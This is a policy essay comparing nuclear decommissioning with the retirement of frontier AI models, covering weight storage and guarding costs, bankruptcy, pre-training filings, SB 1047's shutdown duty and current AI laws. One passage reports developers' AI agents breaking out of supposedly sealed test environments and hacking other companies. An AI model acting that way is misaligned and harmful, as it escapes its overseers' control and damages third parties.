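Nuclear owners have the opposite incentive. An owner who delays dismantling can keep the money invested for longer, and removing the old plant doesn't make anyone pay more for electricity. There are exceptions, such as Palisades in Michigan. The plant had closed, and by the end of 2024 Holtec had spent $172 million there on decommissioning and spent fuel. But the reactor had become worth more running than closed, and the plant returned to operational status in August 2025. Its decommissioning fund, which held $612 million at the end of 2025, can now keep growing.

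Processors can lose their value too. If demand for AI fell sharply, or newer chips made a cluster uneconomic, its owner could be left with a long lease and machines nobody wanted. This would hurt lenders and shareholders, but it wouldn't leave a dangerous site for the public to clean up.

### What a plan could add

A regulator could ask the developer where the freed capacity will go. Usually it would go to serving or training a newer model. Releasing the compute therefore doesn't by itself reduce the amount of AI in use, and this part of a retirement plan would do little for supporters who hope to slow AI development.

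It would also be hard to say precisely which successor received the old model's processors, because large developers can move work between processors from hour to hour, and one model's share may go to dozens of other jobs. If regulators want to know how much compute a company is using to train its next model, they should ask about that model directly.

Nuclear regulators don't try to control the next use of a site either. Once a site meets the standard for unrestricted use, the NRC ends the licence, and the owner can build a warehouse or a gas plant there without the NRC's permission. A rule about what a developer may do with freed processors would in effect be a rule about the successor model, and it would make more sense in the filing required for that model.

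Two other disclosures would be more useful. The first is whether the developer will keep using the model internally after ending public access, for example for research or to produce training data for other models. That may be reasonable, but a regulator who had ordered a withdrawal for safety reasons would want to know. The plan could therefore give end dates for both public and internal use, or explain why internal use will continue.

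The second is proof that someone has cleared the drives before the hardware changes hands. This applies to rented machines going back to a cloud company and old servers going to a second-hand dealer. A developer could attach the erasure records to its final report at little extra cost.

### Bonds for the building

Data centres have something like an ordinary decommissioning problem, because an abandoned one may contain diesel tanks, batteries and cooling equipment that someone has to pay to remove. Other industries already post security for this kind of work. Texas, for example, requires wind farm leases to make the operator responsible for removing its turbines and providing financial assurance for the cost.

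Land-use permits in the United States are largely a local matter, so whether a data centre's owner must post a decommissioning bond depends on the county or town. A bond makes sense where a small community fears being left with a large empty building. The amount would depend on the cost of demolition minus the resale value of the land, the grid connection and the equipment.

But such a bond has almost nothing to do with retiring a model. A data centre may stand for decades and run dozens of models, and one model may run in many data centres with different owners. The bond therefore belongs in the building's permit. If it were in a model's retirement plan, a developer that rents its compute would have to promise to demolish a building that it doesn't own and that will soon be running its next model.

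### What it costs to keep the weights

Storage is the cheapest part of retirement. At an assumed two cents per gigabyte per month, storing a four-terabyte copy of the weights costs $960 a year. Three copies in different places cost about $2,900 a year. A developer could pay for them indefinitely by setting aside about $144,000, if the fund grew at the NRC's 2 per cent a year after inflation. The minimum for the example reactor is nearly 4,000 times that amount.

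Guarding the weights costs more. One security post staffed around the clock takes about five full-time people. At $200,000 each, including overheads, that comes to $1 million a year, which would take a $50 million fund to pay for indefinitely. That is still less than a tenth of the reactor figure. The cost also doesn't grow much with the number of models, because the same guards can protect one model or thirty. A facility that could resist a foreign intelligence service would cost more, perhaps several times more.

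| Item | Assumption | Cost per year | Fund needed at 2 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storing the weights | Three copies, four terabytes each | $2,900 | $144,000 |
| Guarding them | One post staffed at all hours | $1 million | $50 million |
| Keeping one copy running | 20 processors at $3 an hour | $526,000 | $26 million |

The difference between the first and third rows helps explain why a company might readily promise to preserve its old models but not to keep running them. A stored model may also become harder to restart, because its software was written for particular processors and after twenty years engineers might have to rewrite much of it for new ones. A developer that wants a usable archive should keep that software and its documentation along with the weights.

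The closest nuclear comparison for guarding weights is probably the store of spent fuel at Big Rock Point, in Michigan. Workers finished dismantling the reactor years ago, and the NRC released most of the site in 2007. The fuel is still there because the federal government has not collected it. Storing it cost about $3.9 million in 2025, and Holtec Decommissioning International assumes the government will have taken it all away by 2043. Holtec doesn't have to prepay for all those years, but it always keeps one year's costs in a dedicated fund, which its parent company has agreed to top up.

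A similar reserve would suit stored weights well. Any frontier developer could afford it, and if the developer failed, a regulator or court would have a year to find a new custodian. However, the reserve would depend on a parent company, which could fail at the same time. A bank guarantee or a deposit outside the group would be safer.

### Bankruptcy and sale

Anthropic's promise to preserve its models' weights is firm only while the company exists, so it could lapse just when the weights need a new custodian.

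In the United States, a bankrupt company's property becomes part of an estate under section 541 of the Bankruptcy Code. The estate includes intangible property such as trade secrets, so it would almost certainly include the weights. Whoever runs the estate can sell them with the court's approval and is supposed to get a good price for the creditors, but may know nothing about AI safety. A partner that holds a copy under licence might also be able to keep using it, because section 365(n) protects licensees of intellectual property when a bankrupt owner tries to drop the contract.

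Courts have handled sales of other sensitive information. When the genetic-testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, its customers' genetic data was among its most valuable assets. A court approved a sale to a non-profit led by one of the company's founders, and the non-profit promised to follow the existing privacy policies. In such cases the Bankruptcy Code restricts the sale of personal data and lets the court appoint an ombudsman to advise it, but the code has no comparable protection for a dangerous AI model.

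A promise to delete the weights if the company fails may not work either. Once a company files for bankruptcy, an automatic stay generally prevents others from taking control of its property, and managers who destroyed a valuable asset would harm the creditors. Bankruptcy law also overrides many contract terms that take property from a company because it is insolvent. If a developer had arranged for a trustee to destroy the encryption keys on the day the developer filed for bankruptcy, creditors could argue that the arrangement was unenforceable, and they might win. Parliament dealt with a similar problem for nuclear funds by overriding insolvency law in the Energy Act, and AI custody might need a similar provision.

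A legal duty would be easier to enforce in bankruptcy than a private promise, because the automatic stay has an exception for governments enforcing health and safety laws. A bankruptcy trustee can normally abandon property that costs more to keep than it is worth. But in *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection* (1986), which concerned sites contaminated with waste oil, the US Supreme Court held that a trustee may not abandon property in violation of laws that reasonably protect the public from identified hazards. If a law required developers to guard or delete dangerous model weights, a court might apply the same principle to them. Without such a law, the court would have little basis for preventing a trustee from abandoning the weights. In either case, it is uncertain how courts would treat model weights.

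The two dangers need different remedies. Weights that nobody wants to buy may end up on a poorly guarded drive after the last security engineer has left, and a reserve for custody would largely solve that. Weights from a recent frontier model would probably sell quickly, but the buyer might run the model with weaker safeguards or resell it to someone worse, and money in a trust would not prevent this.

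Users would also need help. Suppose a bankrupt developer's main model runs on 50,000 processors at $3 an hour each. Keeping it available for 60 days, the notice Anthropic promises its customers, would cost $216 million, far more than storing and guarding the weights. But customers would still be paying during that time, so the shortfall might be small or even zero. Requiring every developer to deposit the full amount before training would be excessive, and hardest on small companies. A cheaper rule would give customers time to export their records and require a short, orderly shutdown to be paid for before ordinary debts. The reserves that come first at Sizewell C protect safety work in much the same way.

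A solvent developer can also be sold without a bankruptcy court reviewing the sale. When a nuclear plant is sold, the new owner needs the NRC's consent before it takes over the licence. Holtec had to set up its one-year fund at Big Rock Point as a condition of that consent. An AI regulator with a similar power could block a transfer of weights until the buyer had accepted the seller's retirement plan and shown that it could pay for the guards.

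## Filing before training: what can be known and what laws already ask

Before training, a developer can say where it will store a model's weights, how many copies it plans to keep and who will control the encryption keys, but it can only guess what the model will be able to do and who will rely on it. Developers of very large models must notify the European Commission at about the time training starts, but no known law makes them explain at that point how they will retire the model. California nearly required part of such an explanation in 2024.

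### Construction, fuel and the start of training

A British nuclear operator needs an approved decommissioning programme before the main construction work. If training a model is like building a reactor, this rule supports filing a retirement plan before training. The IAEA ties the initial plan to the application to operate, and the nearest equivalent in AI is the decision to release a model. A developer that followed the IAEA rule could finish training, test the model and only then write its plan.

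Supporters of an earlier date can reply that, unlike a reactor without fuel, a model may do harm before anyone releases it. Someone could steal it, or the developer could use a partly trained version inside the company. Testing has risks too. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, mentions several cases in which developers' AI agents broke out of supposedly sealed test environments and hacked other companies. Companies test models both before and after release, so these cases don't prove that unreleased models are dangerous, but they do show that a developer can lose control of a model with no customer involved.

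It also matters how early in the run the danger begins. Laws measure training compute by counting arithmetic operations. Suppose a run will use 3 × 10²⁶ operations, spread evenly over 90 days. At the first step the weights are random, and a stolen copy would be worthless. On the third day the run passes 10²⁵ operations, the level above which the EU's AI Act presumes a model is among the most advanced. The version saved that day would still be poor because training is far from finished, and anyone can already download finished models that used more compute. The danger probably starts when the unfinished model becomes better than any model a thief could get for free, and nobody can predict which day that will be.

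The delivery of fuel may therefore be a better comparison than construction or operation. The IAEA's draft licensing guide makes the initial plan due just before the first nuclear material reaches the site. A training run has no delivery date because the hazard builds up inside the machines, so the last safe date everyone can identify is the day before the run begins. So the purpose of the international rule supports filing before training, even though its wording does not. But this argument covers only the parts of a plan that deal with guarding, counting and erasing copies, since a withdrawal schedule isn't needed until the model has users.

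### What a developer knows beforehand

A frontier training run takes a lot of preparation, which settles much of what a retirement plan would need. According to the AI Act's preamble, developers allocate compute in advance. For that reason, the European Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the run starts, as set out in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

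| Subject | What the developer can state before training | What it can't know yet |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Planned operations, processors and dates | Whether it will add further rounds of training |
| Sites | The data centres that will hold the weights | Which partners it will sign up later |
| Copies | How often the software saves a version, and where backups go | Copies that staff or outside testers will ask for |
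| Access | Whether it means to offer an API, an app or a download | Whether commercial pressure will change that |
| Keys | Who holds them and who can order their destruction | Whether those people will still be there |
| Capabilities | A forecast of average test scores | Particular dangerous skills |
| Dependence | A guess based on its previous model | Which businesses and people will rely on it |
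| Derivatives | Whether it will allow fine-tuning | What others will make by distillation or after a theft |

The developer decides on sites, copies, access and keys, so it can make commitments about them and report any changes. Making these commitments early also saves work. If the training software saves a version every six hours for 90 days, it will produce 360 versions. Engineers will delete most of them during training, and a rule set up beforehand can log each copy automatically.

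Capabilities are harder to predict before training, but some forecasts are possible. A developer that thinks its model doesn't belong in the EU's top category can support its case with forecast test scores, which the European Commission suggests basing on scaling analyses that extrapolate from smaller models. According to OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, the company used smaller models to accurately predict GPT-4's performance on a set of programming problems, as well as its final training error, which it predicted from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. However, GPT-4 reversed the trend on one reasoning test where larger models had been doing worse. An average score is also the wrong thing to predict when a regulator is deciding whether the developer should eventually delete a model. The regulator would want to know whether the model can help someone make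 a biological weapon, and a model can gain that skill suddenly while its average score improves smoothly.

Users' dependence on a model may be even less predictable, because it varies with the people as well as the model. OpenAI could not have predicted from a training budget that some users would hold a vigil for GPT-4o.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British researcher on technology policy, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can still change it easily, but they know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are obvious, the technology has become part of the economy, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was the car. Early in the twentieth century, a British royal commission thought the most serious problem with cars was dust from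 untarred roads, so it could hardly have written sensible rules about smog.

Before a training run, a developer has no users to upset and no revenue from the model to lose, so a regulator could impose many conditions with little disruption, though on very little evidence. After release there is better evidence, but developers and users have more reason to resist, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o.

But the dilemma affects some parts of retirement more than others. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 within hours, which shows that a developer can keep control over access after release, even with a very large number of users. Control over copies is much easier to lose permanently, so early planning is most useful for copies.

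Collingridge recommended decisions that people can easily correct when they turn out to be wrong, and technologies flexible enough to allow this, because he did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. For an AI model, this might mean giving each cloud partner a separate encryption key, or building in a way to cut off some users but not others. A developer can do both without knowing whether anyone will need them.

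This argument has limits. Every option a developer keeps open has a downside, and a regulator could defend almost any early requirement by pointing to harms that nobody can yet foresee. Half of Collingridge's dilemma is that regulators often lack good grounds for acting early. For instance, a rule requiring developers to promise to delete a model on a fixed date would mean deciding whether the model is worth keeping before anyone has seen it.

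### One training run, several models

A nuclear plan covers a particular plant at a fixed site. It's less obvious what an AI plan would cover, because developers keep training a model after the main run, save many versions and often release several under different names.

The European Commission deals with this by defining a model broadly. It counts a model's life from the start of the "large pre-training run", the long run that builds general abilities from a large amount of data. Smaller experimental runs may come before it. Everything the same developer later does to the result, before or after release, counts as part of the same model. This at least gives "before training" a fairly definite meaning and stops a developer from avoiding a duty by calling each update a new product.

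But one plan might then have to cover products with different endings. With a pair like Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a developer might want to withdraw the public version in a year and keep the restricted one for security research. And if a developer made each new version by training the last one further, it would never retire the "model" in the Commission's sense, even though users lost access to one version after another. A retirement plan would have to list the versions separately and give each its own end state.

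Compute thresholds cause a different difficulty, because a model may cross one only after training has begun. Under California's current law, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the original run and any later fine-tuning or other major changes by the developer. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10²⁵ operations on the original run and later decides on two more rounds of training, each using 1.5 × 10²⁵. These bring the total to 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the model crosses the threshold perhaps six months after training began. The developer could have filed before training if it had planned those rounds from the start. Otherwise, the duty to file would arise too late for it to do so, and the rule would need a second trigger for such cases.

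The original developer's plan can't do much once another company modifies the model. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's note on the guidelines, that company becomes the provider of a new model if it uses more than a third of the original compute. Most fine-tuning uses far less, so a company could download published weights, change them considerably, and have no obligations to the EU regulator as the provider of a new model. If its version later proved dangerous, there might be no plan for retiring it and no obvious person to ask for one.

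### The shutdown duty in California's SB 1047

The closest precedent for a retirement filing is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which never became law. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train, as well as some expensive fine-tuned versions. Before starting to train one, a developer would have had to:

- protect it against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers;
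- have the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly;
- write a safety and security protocol, including a detailed description of when it would order a full shutdown;
- publish the protocol, with redactions where necessary, and send the redacted copy to the state's Attorney General, who could demand the full version.

So this was a filing before training, and part of it dealt with stopping the model. Each developer would already have written down its own conditions for a shutdown, which would have addressed one gap that the June 2026 dispute exposed, though it would not have settled what the government could order.

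The bill defined a full shutdown as stopping the training run, the model and all its derivatives, but only those that the developer controlled. It didn't cover stolen copies or derivatives running elsewhere. A developer could also have met the definition without deleting the weights. In nuclear terms, the bill required a reactor's emergency stop but not a decommissioning plan.

Some of the supervision would have ended when the developer withdrew the model. The developer would have had to send the Attorney General a yearly compliance statement only while the model or one of its derivatives was in use or available. It would then have had to keep the protocol on file for another five years. The protocol would have covered stored weights, because it had to apply to possessing a model as well as running it. But the developer would have decided how long to keep the weights, and the bill did not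 require it to choose between storing and deleting them.

Companies that rent out very large computing clusters also had a duty to be able to promptly shut down any machines a customer was using to train or run its models. This would have been a useful backstop if a developer's own controls failed. But again, stopping the machines does not fully release the compute, which also requires clearing the drives before someone else uses them.

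Nobody had to approve the protocol. The bill created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, but one of its main jobs was to approve updates to the definition of a covered model. A developer could start training once it had met the bill's requirements, and the Attorney General could sue over violations afterwards. If a first violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the training compute. For a $100 million run that is $10 million, which would be a modest sum for a company that could afford several such runs.

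California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large system, without considering whether the system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence of how AI was developing, but agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

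Senator Wiener's office published a reply from the bill's author, Scott Wiener, who said the veto left companies without binding restrictions from American policymakers.

Newsom did not object to the shutdown duty or its timing, so the veto is weak evidence against requiring a retirement plan before training. The complaints he did make still matter. Any rule that uses a compute threshold will miss a small model with one dangerous skill, and a developer writing a plan before training can't say much about the settings in which customers will use the model.

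Politicians have since returned to the idea of a shutdown duty, now usually called a "kill switch". Spangler reported in September 2026 that Newsom himself had included one in recent proposals, and that New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, had said her state could look into it. In Congress, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed a bill that would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or fully shut down their systems. In the description Spangler quotes, Lieu talks about being able to stop a system but not about what happens to it afterwards.

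### Current rules and proposals

The rules now in force mostly concern safety testing, security and accident reporting. Beyond these rules, voluntary guidance from NIST deals directly with decommissioning, and the campaign group ControlAI has proposed a licence to train.

| Rule or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | When the developer first has to act | Provision for ending a model |
|---|---|---|---|
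| EU AI Act, Article 52 | In force | Within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ operations | None |
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | A company-wide safety framework, then a report by each model's release | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Registration by that date | None among its main duties |
| NIST's Govern 1.7 | Voluntary, awaiting revision | No set time | Policies for decommissioning and storage |
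| FRONTIER Act | Bill in the US House of Representatives | A company-wide safety framework, then a report by each model's release | Temporary suspension in an emergency |
| ControlAI's training licence | Proposal only | Before training | Shutdown procedures |

Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most, once a model reaches the threshold or the developer knows that it will. The European Commission's *Article 52*, an online copy of the provision as of July 2026, still has that deadline. Under the guidelines, developers should make an estimate before the run, so the notice should normally arrive shortly before training or soon after it starts. If the developer of the example run above made its estimate the day before training and took the full two weeks to file, the run would already have used more than four times the threshold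 by then.

The notice can be very short. It gives the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations, and explains how the developer reached that estimate. The guidelines are not binding, and the duty falls on companies that put a model on the EU market, so a developer planning to use a model only internally might argue that it owed no notice. Still, the notification requirement removes one practical objection to a retirement filing, since a regulator can evidently identify the largest training runs in advance and expect a document about each.

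EU developers must also assess and reduce the most serious risks throughout a model's life. The European Commission describes that life as development, market availability and use. Unlike the IAEA, it has no separate stage for the end. The EU's voluntary code fills a little of this gap with a clause on secure deletion.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, which Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) describes as the stricter version. AGORA, a database of AI laws, has the full text in its entry *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a safety framework covering ten subjects. These include the security of unreleased weights, the response to serious incidents and the risks of using a model internally,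 but not shutdown or retirement. A report on each model is due by the time the developer releases the model, so the law does not require a separate document for each training run.

However, the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from the "storage" of a frontier model, so a developer with a dangerous model in its archive should arguably cover it in the framework. Reading this as a duty to plan the model's disposal would be a stretch. Officials must also review the law's definitions every year and consider whether developers can tell before training that they will be covered. If developers can't tell, enforcing a duty to file before training would be unfair.

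New York Governor Hochul signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* lists its main duties as safety frameworks, reports on individual models and reports of serious incidents. Large developers must also register with a new state office and assess catastrophic risks every quarter. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that the office had opened registration by mid-November and that the Attorney General had announced a team to enforce the law. The office can make rules, so it might later be able to add a question about retirement, if the Act gives it enough authority.

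Illinois also has a frontier AI law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the other two states' laws as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

Govern 1.7 of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework recommends that organisations have a process for phasing out AI systems safely. The accompanying advice is the most complete official description of AI retirement among these texts. Before withdrawing a system, an organisation should consider its users, the other systems that depend on it, the move to a replacement, and any legal duty to keep data. It should also decide where to store the old model and for how long. NIST warns against "irregular or indiscriminate" deletion because investigators or courts may need the model later.

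This is sensible advice, but nobody has to follow it or show a regulator the result. It is written for any organisation that uses AI, including those that only buy it, and doesn't tie the policy to the start of training. NIST is updating the framework and will revise the accompanying advice afterwards, so the wording may change.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the **FRONTIER Act** (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Its duties resemble California's but add independent audits. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office lists no duties on retirement. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer must publish its safety framework within 90 days of first qualifying as a large frontier developer or within a year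 of the law's enactment, whichever is later. A new developer could therefore start, and perhaps finish, its first large training run before its framework was due.

The most relevant part would give the Secretary of Commerce an emergency power to stop a company from developing, releasing or internally using a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and renewal would require a fresh finding. The Secretary would have to state the basis for each order and the conditions for lifting it, and the developer could demand a quick hearing. This would be a clear improvement on the June 2026 directive, which gave Anthropic few details. But the summary describes only suspension and restriction, not orders to delete or store the weights, so a model could remain under repeated 90-day orders without anyone deciding what should finally happen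 to it.

The bill would also bar states from adding their own duties on frontier AI transparency, auditing and incident reporting. Whether that would block a state from requiring retirement plans is debatable. A developer would probably argue that a plan filed with a regulator is a form of transparency about catastrophic risk. The question may not arise soon, because *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor.

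ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* would require developers to get a licence before training any model using more than 10²⁵ operations. The application would include a detailed risk management plan, with procedures for shutting down a system that posed an unacceptable risk. Data centres above a certain size would also need a licence. Of these texts, only this one would let a regulator refuse permission to train because the plan for stopping the model was inadequate.

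The shutdown procedures are for emergencies, and the proposal does not address how to dispose of weights or what to do with models that become obsolete without causing trouble. The regulator would also prohibit both AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks and AI systems that develop other AI systems. Most frontier developers would presumably fight those bans, even if they were willing to file a shutdown plan. Someone who wants retirement plans soon would probably do better to propose them separately.

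## How well plans written in advance have held up

At several American reactors, cost estimates made shortly before dismantling were close to the final bill, though one project cost twice as much as planned. Over longer periods, estimates have been less reliable. In Britain, the expected cost of closing one group of stations almost doubled in sixteen years. Large banks also have to plan for their own failure. When Silicon Valley Bank, First Republic and Credit Suisse collapsed in 2023, authorities improvised much of the response, but some of the earlier preparation was useful.

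### Estimated and final costs at American reactors

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body that works for the electricity industry, compared final costs with estimates made before shutdown. EPRI's *Power Reactor Decommissioning Experience* (2008) gives figures for three plants:

| Plant | Difference from the estimate | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Big Rock Point, Michigan | Within 6 per cent | None singled out |
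| Maine Yankee | Within 8.8 per cent | Stricter state clean-up limit; the main contractor defaulted |
| Connecticut Yankee | 99 per cent over ($427 million became $850 million) | Contract terminated; contaminated concrete; trouble cutting up parts of the reactor |

Maine Yankee did well in difficult circumstances. The state legislature lowered the radiation dose that a member of the public could receive from the cleaned site to 10 millirem a year, from the federal limit of 25. The owner also had to take over the work when its contractor defaulted.

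At Connecticut Yankee, leaking tanks had contaminated the soil and groundwater. Engineers took about 1,000 soil samples from some 200 places. They found that blasting during construction had cracked the bedrock under the tanks and that radioactivity had seeped into the cracks, so workers dug out a block of rock about 25 feet square and up to 16 feet deep. The groundwater work cost $75 million in all, less than 9 per cent of the total. Most of the overrun came from the problems listed in the table.

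EPRI argues that nobody can fully map the contamination under a running plant, because most of it lies beneath equipment that the operator can't move. This limits any early plan, because the operator can record every leak but may not learn how far the leaks spread until the buildings are gone. EPRI used this argument to oppose stricter NRC planning rules, which the commission adopted anyway in 2011.

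An estimate made just before shutdown is a fairly easy test of advance planning, since by then the owner has run the plant for decades. A plant's size, which the owner knows before construction, is a poor guide to cost. Kim and McGrath (2013), in *Factors Impacting Decommissioning Costs*, studied eight American plants and found that the two largest, Trojan and Rancho Seco, were the cheapest to decommission. Both had run for the equivalent of less than ten years at full power, and their owners left many of the buildings standing. Staff were the biggest expense, averaging about 44 per cent of the total, so the cost also depended on how long the work took.

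The NRC's minimum funding formula, which depends on a reactor's power, can set too low an amount. In 2012 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared the formula with detailed cost estimates for twelve reactors. For five of them, the formula's minimum was only 57 to 76 per cent of the estimated cost.

### Plants that closed early

Commonwealth Edison closed the two reactors at Zion, near Chicago, in 1998 because repairs would have cost more than the plant was worth. Its customers had been paying into the decommissioning fund, and according to Inside Climate News' *Decommissioning a Nuclear Plant Can Cost $1 Billion and Take Decades*, those payments stopped when the plant closed. In 2000, the owner planned to leave the reactors standing until about 2013 while the fund grew, and to finish decommissioning in 2025 or 2026.

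The project went differently. According to ENR's *Exelon's Zion Nuclear Plant Contractor Facing Shortfall*, in 2010 the NRC let Exelon, by then the owner, transfer the licence and the liabilities to EnergySolutions, a company with its own waste site in Utah. If the money ran short, the plant could go back to Exelon. As the article's title suggests, this was a real worry for a time. But in a 2016 press release, *Zion Nuclear Power Plant Decommissioning Project on Budget and Ahead of Schedule*, EnergySolutions reported that the work was 88 per cent complete and that it expected workers to receive less than half the radiation dose it had originally allowed for.

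The NRC released most of the Zion site in November 2023, two or three years before the date in the 2000 plan. That plan was wrong about the method, the schedule and who would do the work. The money remained usable because the fund was set aside for decommissioning the plant and was not tied to one way of doing it.

EDF Energy had hoped to run Dungeness B, a nuclear power station in Kent, until 2028 but closed it in June 2021 because of a fault in the reactor core. The National Audit Office's *The decommissioning of the AGR nuclear power stations* (2022) estimated that the unexpected early closure could add between £0.5 billion and £1 billion in costs.

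Once EDF declares a station closed, the decommissioning fund pays for everything. A closed station costs about £140 million a year while it still holds fuel, and £25 million to £35 million after workers have removed it. Workers can't start removing fuel at full speed until the operator has a defuelling plan and the nuclear regulator has approved the safety case. If neither is ready when the station closes, each year of delay costs the fund more than £100 million.

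An AI developer that waits until a model's retirement date is near to plan its withdrawal could be similarly unprepared for an emergency order like the one for Fable 5.

### The fund for Britain's gas-cooled reactors

Dungeness B is one of seven advanced gas-cooled reactor stations, a British design that followed Magnox. In 1996 the government set up the Nuclear Liabilities Fund to pay for decommissioning these seven and Sizewell B, a newer station of a different type. The oldest of them had already been running for twenty years. The fund started with £223 million, according to its *Annual report and accounts 2025* (2025).

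By March 2021 the fund held £14.8 billion, but EDF's estimate of the total cost had reached £23.5 billion. The National Audit Office found that the liabilities had almost doubled since 2004–05, even after inflation. Much of the spending lies many decades ahead and the fund expects its investments to grow, so the gap was not necessarily a shortfall. But costs had been rising faster than the investments, and the government had to add £5.1 billion in 2020 and £5.6 billion in 2022. The second payment was mainly to compensate the fund for the government's own increase in corporation tax. MPs on the Public Accounts Committee saw "a strong likelihood" that taxpayers would have to pay more (NucNet, *‘Significant risk’ costs, which have already doubled since 2004, could rise further*).

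The auditors also criticised the original agreement for giving EDF no financial reason to work efficiently. The fund reimbursed EDF's qualifying costs, and the government had little power to reject a plan for being too expensive. Under new terms agreed in 2021, EDF can gain or lose up to £100 million depending on its performance, mostly on defuelling.

The first result is good, though it covers only one station and one stage. EDF finished removing the fuel from Hunterston B, in Scotland, in April 2025, on time and at the lower end of the cost estimates. A year later the station passed to the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, and the Nuclear Liabilities Fund has spent about £370 million on it so far, according to the fund's *Hunterston B becomes first UK AGR Site to transfer to Government* (2026). Workers will probably not clear the site until the next century.

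In March 2025 the Nuclear Liabilities Fund held £20.7 billion against expected spending of £27.2 billion up to 2121, and it projected a surplus. That projection relies heavily on a £4.1 billion portfolio of shares, property, infrastructure and similar assets, which the fund expects to be worth more than £30 billion in today's money in about thirty years. To reach that, the portfolio would have to grow by nearly 7 per cent a year after inflation, unless the fund adds more money. It earned 6.9 per cent a year over the last ten years, apparently before inflation. The forecast looks optimistic to me, though the government has guaranteed to cover any shortfall.

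The policy of funding decommissioning in advance may also be changing. In July 2026 the Public Accounts Committee wrote to the Treasury and the energy department about what the title of its *Letter to the Permanent Secretary at HM Treasury* (2026) calls "the decision to no longer pre-fund decommissioning". The fund was still investing two months later, when it gave the investment firm Brookfield an initial $1 billion to manage, according to IPE's *UK Nuclear Liabilities Fund selects Brookfield to manage initial $1bn* (2026). But if ministers have decided to pay future costs out of taxation, they will have abandoned the principle behind the fund after thirty years, when a decommissioning plan may have to last a century.

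### How far the American funds have been tested

The American funds look healthier. The NRC's *Summary of Staff Biennial Review and Findings* (2026) reports that all 23 closed reactors in the review passed the latest funding check, though some owners had to offer extra guarantees because the fund alone was too small. The closed reactors' funds held about $11.5 billion in total at the end of 2024.

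Passing this check means the owner can probably pay the currently estimated cost. The estimate may still be wrong, as it was at Connecticut Yankee. The owner there could pay the extra cost because federal regulators allowed it to charge electricity customers more. According to EPRI, this happened in every case where groundwater contamination raised costs and the owner had to ask for more money.

Some of the success credited to advance funding is therefore due to customers who had little choice about paying. An AI developer's customers, by contrast, can move to a competitor if retiring a model proves expensive, and no regulator will approve a surcharge on them.

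### Spent fuel and the missing repository

Maine Yankee's owner finished decommissioning the plant in 2005, but 542 metric tons of spent fuel are still on the site, according to the Decommissioning Collaborative's *Maine Yankee*. Under a 1982 law, the federal government was supposed to start collecting spent fuel from power companies in 1998. It never did, because it has not opened a permanent repository. The companies sued and won damages, at a cost to taxpayers of $12.2 billion, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The $12.2 Billion Nuclear Waste Bill* (2026).

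Owners had based their plans on the government's promise. According to *D&D Dollars*, an ANS report of a 2002 conference, the manager of the Trojan project in Oregon said the company would take down its fuel store in about 2018, assuming that a repository opened on schedule, and expected to leave the turbine building standing until then. The fuel is still at Trojan. Britain has no permanent repository either, so spent fuel from the gas-cooled reactors goes into storage at Sellafield.

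The owners' plans were reasonable, and more detail would not have helped. A company can set aside money for disposal and describe how it will pack the fuel, but only a government can provide the repository. Similarly, an AI developer could promise to hand its old weights to a secure national archive, but it could not keep that promise if nobody had built one.

### What planning can take credit for

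Comparing Sellafield with Maine Yankee doesn't show how much money early planning saves. Decommissioning Sellafield, which had no early plan, may cost £190.7 billion, and decommissioning Maine Yankee cost about $700 million in 2018 dollars. But Sellafield made plutonium for weapons and reprocessed fuel from many reactors, while Maine Yankee was a single power station. Later power stations also had better designs, stricter regulators and more complete records than Britain's first nuclear sites. Any of these could have lowered the cost, and they mostly arrived together, so it's very hard to say how much each one contributed.

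The completed American projects also provide very little evidence about planning before construction. All eight plants that Kim and McGrath studied started up between the early 1960s and the mid-1970s, long before the 1988 rule required funding plans. Their owners planned for decommissioning partway through operation or near the end of it, so the results are evidence about planning before dismantling.

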